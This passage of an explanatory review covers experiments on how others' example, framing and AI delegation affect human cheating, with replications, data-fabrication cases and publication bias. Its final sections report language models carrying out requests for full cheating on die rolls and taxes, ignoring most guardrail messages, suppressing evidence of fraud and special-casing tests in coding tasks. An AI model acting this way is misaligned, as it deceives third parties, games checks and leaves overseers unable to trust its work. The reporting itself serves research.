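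The model correctly predicts that accurate information would increase lying among people who had guessed too low and reduce it among people who had guessed too high, but it gets the direction of the average change wrong. Participants without information believed that about 32% of others lied, when about 28% did. With α at one half, the model predicts that accurate information would cut lying by four points. Lying rose slightly instead, which Le Maux and colleagues attribute to a stronger reaction among people who had guessed too low. Lying rose by 16 points (before rounding) in that group and fell by 8 in the other.

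There is a serious flaw in the comparison behind that asymmetry, which would mean that honest people are easier to corrupt than dishonest people are to reform. Le Maux and colleagues sorted participants anew in each round, after those with information had had a chance to correct their guesses. Without information, a person who expects much lying is often a liar, perhaps because people assume that others are like themselves. With information, most guesses are close to the truth, and whether someone guesses slightly too high or too low depends largely on chance. Each category then contains a more even mixture of liars and honest people, so the categories' rates of lying would move closer together even if nobody changed their behaviour.

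Regression to the mean causes a related problem in experiments that measure people before and after they get information. People selected for an unusually low score tend to score nearer the average next time, whatever happens in between. In Isler and Gächter's number-guessing game, for example, an honest player has a one-in-ten chance of a match each round. Over 20 rounds, honest players should claim two matches on average, but by chance some will claim none and others five.

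Suppose that all players are honest, that each guesses a stranger made as many claims as they did, and that the stranger has no influence on them. Those who guess too low will mostly have been unlucky. The odds imply that they would average about 1.1 claims in the first 20 rounds and 2 in the next 20, while those who guess too high would fall from about 3 claims to 2. Luck alone would therefore make underestimators appear to become more dishonest and overestimators appear to become more honest.

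### A cleaner test with random strangers

Isler and Gächter criticised Rauhut's design because everyone in it got the same information about the group, and because people's expectations were not randomly assigned. They recruited 815 people online in the United States and Britain, who each played two sets of 20 rounds. Between the sets, 329 participants saw how many claims a randomly chosen stranger had made. The rest were in three control groups, which saw nobody's results. One group played without partners, and the other two played with partners, whose totals one of these groups also guessed. None of the control groups changed its behaviour significantly between the two sets.

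The main result is that each additional claim by the stranger raised a participant's own total by about 0.1. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because strangers were assigned at random and their totals were therefore unrelated to the participant's own luck. Participants who saw an above-average total made 0.66 more claims in the second half than in the first, and those who saw a below-average total made 0.28 fewer. The control groups made 0.13 more. The difference between seeing a more and a less dishonest stranger was therefore about one claim in 20 rounds, worth 47 cents.

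Isler and Gächter also split the participants by whether the stranger had surprised them. Unexpected dishonesty had 1.7 times as much influence as unexpected honesty, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Regression to the mean could also affect this comparison, because the participants' own guesses help decide which group they fall into. The evidence that bad examples have more influence than good ones is therefore much weaker than the evidence that examples have any influence.

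The experiment in Rennes suggests an effect of similar size. Among participants with information, those who learned that all four others had lied in the last round were about six percentage points more likely to lie than those who learned that none had. Among participants who learned nothing, the others' behaviour made no significant difference, as one would expect if the information caused the effect. On the same scale, the effect that Isler and Gächter found is ten percentage points. So observing people who all lie, rather than people who are all honest, seems to increase one's own lying by roughly six to ten percentage points.

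An effect of this size would not normally start a cascade like the one in Granovetter's model. Suppose an advertising campaign directly raises the share of people who lie by 10 percentage points, and each ten-point rise leads another 1% of people to lie by example. That extra point then adds a tenth of a point, and so on, for a total increase of about 11 points. But if a few people would change suddenly once cheating reached a certain level, they could cause a jump in lying across the population that one could not predict from the average effect.

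The 20 rounds in Rennes give a partial check on whether lying snowballs through groups. Lying increased over time even among people who knew nothing about the others. If it were snowballing, information about the others should have made it rise faster at all three levels of pay. With that information, lying rose faster at the low and high levels but more slowly at the very high level.

Smaller recent experiments also show people shifting towards a bad example, but the effect doesn't look much bigger. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, 31 participants (after one exclusion) tried to predict the choices of a dishonest group and an honest one, and also made their own choices. They cheated in 70% of their own trials in the dishonest-group condition and 60% in the honest-group condition. They had cheated in 55% in a baseline condition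 with no group, so there is no sign that the honest group made them more honest.

### Companions who justify it and partners who profit

The experiments with the strongest bad examples come from criminology. In 2013 Paternoster and colleagues found that brief exposure to a peer who broke the rules made participants more likely to break them. Mercer, Crocetti and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the influence of deviant peers on own deviancy*, repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with different payments. They told 69 students that the study was about memory. The students could earn up to €10 for recalling words or other items, and they could easily cheat. Some of them watched a supposed fellow participant say that she was going to cheat, explain why that was all right, and then do it.

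Some students in both groups cheated, but those who had met the cheat did so significantly more. Mercer and colleagues report that the effect went in the same direction as the original but differed in size. A sample of 69 is too small to measure the size well. Still, this finding is more secure than that of Gino and colleagues, because a different team in a different country has repeated it and no such check exists for theirs.

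The Dutch student's performance also resembles an advertisement for a cheating tool more than a number on a screen does, because she announced the cheating and gave a justification for it, as Cluely's manifesto does. She may have changed what students thought others approve of, as well as what they thought others do. The experiment can't separate these two effects, or show whether her justification would have influenced students who hadn't seen her get away with cheating.

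People may also lie more because their partners profit. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 123 experimental conditions in 34 papers, with 10,923 participants. It included only tasks in which participants' payments depended on each other and more than one group member could lie. In repeated tasks, participants lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased over the rounds.

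Much of this evidence comes from one task, the dyadic die-rolling game, which supplied 68,500 of the 87,771 decisions in the meta-analysis. One person rolls a die and reports the result, then a second person does the same. Both are paid only if their reports match, and they get more for a higher match. In the original version, the second person can earn €6 by lying if the first falsely reports a six, compared with €1 after a report of one. A partner's lie therefore sets an example, but it also raises the reward for lying and gives the second person an excuse, since an honest report would usually cost both of them money.

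Someone who watches an advertisement has no such partner, so the correlation between partners probably overstates an advertisement's effect. The correlation is more relevant to a team whose members share a bonus and must all sign the same safety report, because once one person makes a false entry, the others can lose their bonus by being honest.

The partner's identity may matter less than the experiment with the T-shirts suggests. Jankowski, Erlbruch and Tepe (2025), in *Partisan Homogeneity Does Not Increase Collaborative Corruption*, found that pairing people with supporters of the same party did not make them cheat together more. Having an excuse may matter more than having a dishonest partner. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, a preregistered Hungarian study, a side benefit to charity had a larger effect on cheating than a dishonest partner did.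 Companies that sell hidden help as a remedy for unfair interviews or pointless coursework also offer an excuse, though a less altruistic one.

### From the laboratory to an advertisement

A peer in the same room gives better evidence than an advertiser. The students in Pittsburgh saw somebody like themselves take the money and leave, while viewers of Cluely's launch video saw a founder promoting his product. An undisclosed paid video by a student falls in between. None of these experiments tested the effect of an example as remote from the observer as job applicants on TikTok are from an engineer on a safety team.

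Unlike the experiments, advertisements can exaggerate how common cheating is. Le Maux and colleagues and Isler and Gächter gave participants true information, so people who had expected too much lying learned that it was less common than they thought. This is one reason the average effects were small. A company that says everyone cheats only raises people's estimates, so no opposite shift offsets its effect on those who believe it. However, it can do little to people who already expect widespread cheating.

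The sums of money were small, and it is unclear which way larger ones would change the results. In Rennes, lying fell from about 32% to 20% of rounds when the pay was 40 times higher, but information had much the same effect at every pay level. In the experiments that Leib and colleagues combined, groups lied more when the financial incentives were higher. None of these participants could lose a job or a degree. Leib and colleagues also found less lying when it hurt a third party. Hiding a failed safety test may put other people at risk, so seeing others do it could be less tempting than seeing others cheat in a game paid for by a university.

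How the effect changes over time is just as uncertain. Most of these experiments measured behaviour within minutes of the bad example, and the effect may be gone by the next day. But a student may see hundreds of videos over a year, and their combined effect can't be measured in a single session.

Nearly all the experiments also measured lying in the same task in which participants had seen or heard about others lying. The question that matters for AI oversight is whether lying spreads to a different task. In *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) used laboratory and field experiments to study when norm violations spread from one situation to another.

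Isler and Gächter's participants also saw a stranger's choices in a game about cooperation. Those who then changed their own choices in that game shifted by 2.3 claims in the honesty task, in one direction or the other, compared with 1.6 for those who had not. The control groups, which saw no strangers' choices, showed no such difference. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that some people may be easily influenced in general, which is different from a bad example in one setting making them dishonest in another.

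The same experiment gives a rough estimate of what an advertisement could do. If it convinced someone that a typical peer cheats in ten more rounds out of 20 than they had thought, and they took this as seriously as a real peer's record, they would make about one extra false claim. If only one viewer in ten believed the advertisement, the average increase would be a tenth of a claim per viewer. Individual totals in Isler and Gächter's game vary so much from one half to the other that an experimenter would need more than 8,000 people in each group to detect that increase reliably. An advertisement seen by millions could therefore reduce honesty by an amount that a laboratory experiment of the usual size would miss.

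## Laboratory experiments on framing, and their replications

Cluely's slogan changed how cheating sounded but not what anyone could gain by it. Framing is a change in the wording or presentation of a choice that leaves its payoffs the same. Between 2008 and 2014, several famous experiments suggested that framing, such as a signature in a different place or a label on a box, could sharply change how many people cheat. If that were true, a slogan could do real damage even if it convinced nobody that other people cheat. Researchers have since repeated several of these experiments with far more participants, and most of the effects disappeared.

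### Recalling the Ten Commandments

Mazar and colleagues asked some students to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others to list ten books they had read in high school. All then did the matrix task. Among students who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the commandments claimed 2.77. Students who couldn't cheat solved about three grids whichever list they had written, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

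Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 laboratories and 5,786 students in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (2018). The laboratories all followed one protocol, which was fixed in advance and which Mazar, Amir and Ariely approved. The main analysis used the 19 laboratories, with 4,674 students, that met the entry criteria or had permission for an exception. Students who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who listed books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. This interval rules out a reduction close to the 1.45 grids in the original study.

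With all 25 laboratories included, the difference was 0.17 grids, again in the opposite direction to the one predicted. No laboratory found a significant reduction, and the results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance. The reminder also did not work noticeably better where students were more religious.

The students may hardly have cheated, in which case a reminder had little cheating to reduce. Among those who listed books, students who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than students who could not, and chance could explain that difference. The incentive was weak because only two randomly chosen participants in each study received $10 per grid. In a study of 200 students, claiming one extra grid was worth ten cents on average.

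Verschuere and colleagues also tried the original scoring method, which compares the number of grids students claimed to have solved when they could cheat with the number experimenters could verify when students couldn't cheat. On this measure, students overclaimed by 0.56 grids after listing books and by 0.83 after recalling the commandments. Some of both gaps may come from students who solved a grid but forgot to circle the numbers. So there is no sign that the reminder helped, though it might help where the temptation is stronger.

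This result removes one of the best-known supports for the theory of self-concept maintenance. But Mazar and colleagues proposed that people can cheat and still feel honest either by not thinking about their moral standards or by describing what they did in kinder terms. The commandments experiment and its replication tested only the first of these, while the worry that products sold as "assistance" make cheating easier to excuse depends on the second.

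### Signing before or after

People usually sign a form at the bottom, after they have already had the chance to lie. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people earned money by solving puzzles and then reported their income and travel expenses on a mock tax form. A third experiment used records from 13,488 car insurance customers. Governments around the world worked to put the idea into practice.

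*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, none of which found that signing first reduced dishonesty. The 2012 paper's five authors all joined the project for the last study, which repeated their first experiment with 1,235 people. Signing first had lowered claimed performance by about one standard deviation in the original experiment, but the difference in the repeat was 0.04 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce.

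Unlike the students in the Ten Commandments replication, these participants cheated a lot. In the sixth study, 56% of the comparison group cheated, so there was plenty of cheating for an effective cue to prevent. Kristal and colleagues stress that they compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom. They did not test whether honour codes and oaths work better than nothing.

Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data. Customers had reported their odometer readings, and those who signed first appeared to have driven 26,098 miles since their last report, against 23,671 for the others. Insurers tend to charge more for more miles, so the higher figure looked like a sign of honesty. But the two groups had differed before the experiment began, with average readings of 59,693 and 75,035 miles. Random assignment of over 13,000 customers should not produce a gap of 15,000 miles,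 which is about 18 times its standard error. The researchers suggested that the randomisation had failed, and they put the data online.

In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog on which three behavioural scientists check published research, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. One sign was that the distances were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped, whereas the distances real drivers cover cluster around a typical value. The journal retracted the paper the next month. Ariely, who had dealt with the insurer, denied fabricating anything. In 2023 the same blog presented evidence of tampering in the paper's first laboratory experiment, which Gino had handled. She also denies wrongdoing.

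Kristal and colleagues published their failed replication more than a year before anyone publicly identified the fabrication. Repeating the study with enough people was sufficient to show that the effect was unreliable, even though none of the replicators had publicly raised suspicions of fraud.

### Bankers, "cheaters" and free will

Other experiments tried to change how people saw themselves. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) studied 128 employees of a large international bank, asking some about their jobs and the rest about their everyday lives. Each banker then tossed a coin ten times and reported the results online, with about $20 at stake on each toss. The bankers asked about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of tosses, and those asked about their jobs reported 58.2%. If the coins were fair, the two groups lied about roughly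 3% and 16% of their losing tosses, respectively.

Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking favours dishonesty. This matters for AI oversight because it implies that people can be honest at home but less honest when they think as members of their profession.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty when bankers thought about their jobs (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, 2019). Cohn and colleagues replied that banks decide whether to take part, so the banks with the worst cultures may have refused. That objection is reasonable, but the original finding comes from a single bank that had also agreed to take part. Both results could be right about the banks they studied. Experiments at AI companies would face the same difficulty,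 since a company with something to hide has little reason to let researchers in.

*When cheating would make you a cheater* (Bryan, Adams and Monin, 2013) reported that participants claimed less money they weren't entitled to when the instructions said "please don't be a cheater" than when they said "please don't cheat". Bryan and colleagues argued that the noun describes the person and not just the act, and that people are keener to avoid such a description. If they are right, Cluely's manifesto uses the less threatening form, since it invites readers to start cheating, not to become cheaters.

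In earlier work on the same idea, Bryan and others found that people were more likely to vote after answering questions about being "a voter" than about voting. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) tested this in a much larger field experiment and found no effect on turnout. The two teams disagree about whether the elections were comparable. Voting also differs from cheating, so the 2016 finding lowers confidence in the "cheater" result but does not refute it.

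Disbelief in free will is closer to what a manifesto is meant to achieve, because it gives people an argument for not blaming themselves. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) had 30 students read either a neutral passage or one claiming that science had shown free will to be an illusion. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer that displayed each answer unless they pressed the space bar, supposedly because of a glitch. Students who had read that free will was an illusion let more answers appear.

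*Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies, with between 162 and 982 participants, that largely failed to reproduce the increase in cheating. The passages also did not reliably change what people believed about free will. Reading a start-up's manifesto once might likewise leave someone's view of cheating unchanged.

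### The sunglasses labelled as fake

*The Counterfeit Self* (Gino, Norton and Ariely, 2010) tested whether people behave less honestly when they wear sunglasses they believe are counterfeit. Such sunglasses are the closest older analogue to a cheating tool because, like a hidden interview assistant, they help their owner give a false impression. The study also bears on spillover, meaning a change in honesty that carries over from one setting to another, because wearing fake sunglasses has nothing to do with the number puzzles used to measure honesty.

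In the first experiment, 85 female students thought they were helping with marketing research. They chose between pairs of products, some authentic and some counterfeit. Regardless of their choices, a computer told a random half that they seemed to prefer counterfeits. It sent these students to a box labelled "Counterfeit Sunglasses", and the others to a box presented as authentic sunglasses by Chloe. Both boxes held genuine designer sunglasses worth about $300 a pair.

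The students wore the sunglasses while they walked around for five minutes and then did the matrix task, for 50 cents a grid. They dropped their worksheets in a recycling box before writing down their scores, so cheating looked safe. But a small difference in one grid let the experimenters match each worksheet to the student's report.

A second experiment, with 91 women, didn't mention preferences and openly assigned participants "fake" or real sunglasses based on a letter in their study ID. A later experiment, with 100 women, added a group who were told nothing about the sunglasses.

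| Share who overstated their score | Told "fake" | Told "authentic" | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 students, told they preferred one kind | 71% | 30% | – |
| 91 students, openly assigned | 69% | 26% | – |
| 100 students, openly assigned | 74% | 30% | 42% |

The last row suggests that the "fake" label increased cheating and the "authentic" label did little to reduce it. But each group had only 33 or 34 students, so the increase of 31 percentage points over the students who heard nothing has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 54 points.

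In a separate experiment, 79 women wore the sunglasses while judging other people. Those wearing supposedly fake pairs thought the people they knew were more likely to do things like pad an expense report (5.3 on a nine-point scale, against 4.3 among the other women). They also trusted common excuses less. The sunglasses seem to have shifted the descriptive norm, even though nobody had given the women any information about others.

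Gino and colleagues attribute these results to a feeling of inauthenticity. Students wearing supposedly fake sunglasses agreed more with statements such as "Right now, I feel alienated from myself", and students who agreed more also cheated more. The link between alienation and cheating is only a correlation, because the experimenters randomly assigned the sunglasses but not the feelings. Some other difference between students could have caused both.

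### How far to trust the sunglasses

Gino and colleagues have some evidence that the participants did not guess the purpose of the study and play along, which is a particular concern when the experimenter openly handed them something marked as fake. The researchers described the experiments to 86 other students and asked them to predict the results. These students expected cheating, but about the same amount in every group. If they did not guess the hypothesis, the participants may not have either.

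The size of the effect is harder to accept. A label on a box supposedly raised cheating by about 40 percentage points, while other people's example raised it by roughly six to ten points in the experiments on contagion. In the first experiment, the two groups' claimed scores differed by about one standard deviation. The first signing experiment reported a difference of about the same size, but a later test with 1,235 people found no effect.

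One set of averages also looks odd. The students judged whether a square had more dots on its left or right side, and earned ten times as much for answering "right", whether or not that was correct. According to the article, each block had 17 trials with clearly more dots on the left and 25 ambiguous ones. Students wearing supposedly fake sunglasses answered "right" in about 68% of the trials where that was clearly wrong, but in only 51% of the ambiguous ones. For students wearing supposedly authentic sunglasses, the figures were 56% and 42%. One would expect the opposite, since even an honest person will often answer "right" when the picture is unclear. The article may have swapped the two trial counts, which would explain the pattern. Only the data could settle this, and Gino and colleagues did not publish them with the article, which was common practice in 2010.

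No direct replication of the study appears to exist, so the best evidence for this kind of spillover is a set of small experiments on female students, with measurements taken within minutes. Even if the effect is real, it concerns people who use a deceptive product. The study gives no reason to think that seeing an advertisement for fake sunglasses would make anyone cheat.

### What the data cases discredit

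Harvard Business School (2022) examined four allegations of research misconduct about papers by Gino. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues recount in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that Harvard put her on leave in June 2023 after an 18-month investigation and asked for four articles to be retracted. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university, which revoked her tenure in May 2025.

One of the four articles bears directly on *The Counterfeit Self*, which was not among them. *The Moral Virtue of Authenticity* (Gino, Kouchaki and Galinsky, 2015) presented five studies suggesting that people feel more immoral when they feel inauthentic, which is close to the mechanism proposed for the sunglasses. Data Colada found that 20 participants in the fourth study had answered "Harvard" when asked for their year in college, and that almost all of these entries strongly favoured the hypothesis. The journal retracted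 the paper in 2023. The sunglasses study therefore lost some of its supporting evidence, although nobody has shown anything wrong with its own data.

Tampered data are not evidence for or against an effect. Signing first looks ineffective because thousands of people in honest experiments did not respond to it. The fabrication only helps explain why people had believed it worked. The Ten Commandments result, by contrast, could have come from an honest experiment that produced a large difference by chance.

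It is sensible to give little weight to studies that nobody has repeated, such as the sunglasses and the 2009 contagion experiments, without declaring them false. Many Co-Authors asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors about their data, but it posts their answers without checking them. The cases also provide little evidence about research by unconnected teams. Isler and Gächter's experiment with random strangers and the study of lying at the University of Rennes rely on neither Gino's data nor Ariely's.

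### Publication bias

Publication bias, the tendency to publish successes and shelve failures, is probably a bigger problem for this literature than fraud. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 565 experiments covering 44,050 choices. The experiments used die-roll tasks, matrix tasks, coin flips and games in which one player can profit by sending another a false message. Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all their measures of dishonesty. They also found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies, so laboratory rates of cheating may not carry over to workplaces.

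Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, extracted 286 tests of the main hypotheses from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had collected. About two thirds were statistically significant. He then applied z-curve, a method based on how strong the significant results are. If studies are large enough to detect real effects reliably, many of their results should clear the threshold for significance by a wide margin. If results instead cluster just above the threshold, with few just below it, many studies probably found no significant effect and went unpublished.

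Bartoš estimated that if researchers repeated the significant dishonesty studies exactly, about 38% would be significant again, with a 95% interval from 26% to 49%. He also estimated that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, were significant.

That second figure limits how many of the significant results could be false. Call it d. If there is no real effect, a test still comes out significant 5% of the time. In the worst case, every real effect is detected, which leaves the most room for false ones among the rest. The share of significant results that are false can then be at most

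(1/d − 1) × 0.05/0.95.

With d = 0.082, this gives 59%. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 22% to 100%, and is an upper bound rather than a best guess. Bartoš coded all the tests himself, but the conclusions barely changed when he replaced a quarter of the tests with simulated results from well-run studies. All the articles date from before 2019, and research practices may have improved since.

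None of this shows which individual results are false. Bartoš suggests trusting studies more if they have large samples, very small p-values and open data. The sunglasses study does well on p-values but badly on sample size and open data. The first signing experiment also had a very small p-value, which shows that this criterion proves little on its own.

### Oaths seem to work, sometimes

Despite these failures, there is evidence that words can affect honesty. The best comes from *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2025), in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a tax game for real money. Before reporting their income, some took one of 21 oaths and others took none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax that people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly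 halved evasion.

The other 11 oaths had no statistically significant effect, so an oath's content matters. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would be most effective, although the experts came closer. It is therefore risky to assume, just from reading a slogan, that it weakens honesty or that it is harmless.

People who take an oath promise not to lie, whereas the cues that failed, listing commandments and signing at the top of a form, don't require people to think about the lie they are about to tell. Having to make a commitment may also explain why the interface through which people delegate a task to an AI can change how much they cheat. People who only watch advertisements for cheating tools make no such commitment. Customers who install the software and switch it on before an interview have made a more deliberate choice, so any effect of framing is more likely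 to appear among users than among viewers.

The oaths also pushed people towards honesty, whereas an invitation to cheat would have to work against whatever reluctance people already have. No experiment has established that such an invitation would have an effect of similar size.

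## Experiments in which people cheat through AI

The experiments closest to using a cheating tool are about machine delegation, which means having an AI or other program do a task for someone. Software that completes a student's coursework fits that description well, but an interview assistant like Cluely fits it less well because applicants still have to say the answers it secretly shows them.

### Rules, training data and a dial

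*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most using the die-roll task. In the first main study, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes. People were randomly assigned to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the other three had to let a simple program report for them, and each of these groups instructed it in a different way.

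| Group | What participants did | Fully honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported themselves | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Wrote rules | Said what the program should report for each number from one to six | About 75% |
| Chose training data | Picked an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal | Turned a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

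In a second study, with 801 people, participants who were offered a program could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, and they were about as honest as the people who had been forced to delegate. The share who delegated was similar for every method, although Köbis and colleagues had expected it to be higher for vaguer ones. There is therefore little sign that people sought out a program because it made cheating comfortable, at least when only a few cents were at stake.

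The 15% who looked honest are barely more than the 14% expected if everyone had set the dial at random, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But random choice can't be the whole explanation. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could. That is roughly 28% to 42% of everyone who used it, compared with the 14% expected from random choice. Still, some people who chose the setting just below full accuracy may have seen it as a compromise rather than a lie.

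The 95% figure is unusually high. Participants saw the rolls on a screen, so they lacked full privacy, which tends to make people more honest in this task. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's private version, the figure was 39%. With more privacy, the group that reported for itself might have cheated more, which might have narrowed the gap between it and the dial group.

### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences between the methods to plausible deniability. A person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has clearly asked for a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit hasn't told the program how to earn more, and can say, or believe, that they never asked it to cheat. This fits Mazar and colleagues' theory that people cheat only as much as they can while still feeling honest.

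Plausible deniability accounts for the order of the three methods, but not for the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, because they had no deniability. Köbis and colleagues had not predicted that drop. These people may have found it easier to write one dishonest rule than to enter eight false numbers, or they may have felt less responsible for what a program reported. The researchers asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions in all four main studies and found no clear pattern. So the evidence for plausible deniability is that vaguer methods led to more cheating, and nobody has yet observed the mechanism directly.

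If the explanation is right, it supports George Cusack's complaint that apps marketed as help are worse than those sold openly for cheating, since Cluely's customers can hardly claim they didn't know what the software was for. But the experiments varied how people instructed the program and didn't test the effect of marketing.

### Written instructions, and who carries them out

Few people instruct an AI with a dial, and in the third study 390 people instead wrote instructions in ordinary language for a chatbot and for a human agent. They also reported die rolls themselves. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating. A language model classified 26% of the instructions that way, and independent human readers classified 40% that way. The rate was much closer to the one for explicit rules than to the roughly 85% for the dial. There was no clear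 evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human agent to.

The agents' behavior differed much more than the requests they received. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for complying. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the human agents did so, compared with 93% of GPT-4 runs, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when agents unknowingly received instructions written for the other kind of agent. At these rates, replacing human assistants with such a model would more than double full cheating, even if nobody's wishes changed.

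In a supplementary experiment, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Buying a product advertised for cheating is more like choosing an agent this way than like writing a prompt.

### The tax game and the guardrails

The fourth study replaced die rolls with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. This time, people asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%. A two-point difference would matter to a tax authority, but it is much smaller than the effect of the dial.

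When people asked for full evasion, 26% of human agents and 61% of GPT-4's runs declared no income. Both kinds of agent declared all of it in 35% of cases. The other 39% of human agents declared part of the income, which GPT-4 did only 4% of the time. In this game, then, human agents were no more likely than GPT-4 to be fully honest.

Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails in the form of short messages meant to stop a model from cheating. One said in general terms that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity". Another said that inaccurate reports of die rolls are dishonest, and a third forbade misreporting "under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request.

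Without guardrails, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating on die rolls, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, became mostly honest with any of the guardrail messages in either position. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the guardrail was an outright ban at the end of the user's request. The ban was also the most effective message in the tax game. Bans are hard to use widely because someone has to write one for every task, and a company that sells a cheating tool has no reason to add them.

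### What newer models do

All four models are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the die-roll or tax experiments with models from 2026. Related tests suggest the results would depend heavily on the model. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told models to suppress evidence of fraud and violence in order to protect a company. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always complied and DeepSeek v3.2 refused only once, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused.

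A model can refuse a user's dishonest request and still cheat in its own work. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks and recorded whether they cheated, for instance by writing code that handled a test as a special case. GPT-5.2, which had always refused to hide evidence, cheated in all 60 of its trials. GPT-6.1 Sol and the Claude 5.5 models, all released in September or October 2026, never cheated. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show what those models would do if a user asked for a false tax return.

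*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates lies a model tells on instruction from lies it tells because of an incentive alone. It tested 18 models as customer service agents, after checking that each one knew what the company owed the customer. The rate of lying without instructions varied greatly between model families and fell after further training aimed at honesty. Developers can therefore change how often models lie, so the rates in Köbis and colleagues' experiments are not a fixed property of AI.

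### Lying to a machine

Automation can also replace the person being lied to, as when an applicant answers questions from software instead of an interviewer. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, had people toss a coin ten times at home, where nobody could check the results, and paid them two Swiss francs for every success they claimed.

People who reported to an experimenter in a voice call claimed successes in about 54% of coin tosses, and people who filled in an online form claimed about 62%. If the coins were fair, the first group lied about 7.6% of their losing tosses and the second group lied about 23.4%. People claimed 55.9% successes in a text chat with the experimenter and 60.1% when a recorded voice asked for the results. The presence of a person therefore seems to have mattered more than whether people spoke or typed.

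Maréchal and colleagues think people lied less to a person because they cared what that person thought of them. Claims of eight or more successes, which look suspicious, were almost three times as common with a machine, while claims of six or seven were about equally common. But the data come from 2013 and 2014, and a recorded voice is a poor substitute for today's conversational AI. People might care more about the impression they make on a chatbot that responds to them than on a recording.

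In a second experiment, participants tossed coins and reported the results, then chose whether to report another round by phone or by form. Each extra success claimed in the first round made a person about four percentage points more likely to choose the form. People inclined to cheat seem to prefer machines, so a study that finds users of cheating tools less honest than other people would not show that the tools made them less honest.

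### Human and algorithmic auditors

Liars in the coin experiment could not be caught. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) added checks and penalties in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*. Each of 170 students drew a card numbered from one to six and reported the number, knowing that one winner per session would receive €15 times the number reported. The students did not know that almost every card was a two, so the researchers could see who had lied.

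Either a person or a program then decided whether to check the winner's card and whether to punish a false report. Larger claims and larger lies carried more risk. Someone who drew a two and claimed a six had a 40% chance of ending up with €15 instead of €90, so the lie paid €60 on average, while the truth paid €30. In half of the conditions, students were told these rules. In the others, the same rules applied, but students knew only that a person or a machine would decide.

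| Auditor and rules | Honest | Lied, but not to the maximum | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person, secret | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, secret | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When the rules were disclosed, facing a person or a machine made almost no difference. When the rules were secret, 47% of students claimed a six to the machine and 21% to the person. The 95% confidence interval for this 26-point difference runs from roughly 6 to 46 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The overall share of liars did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

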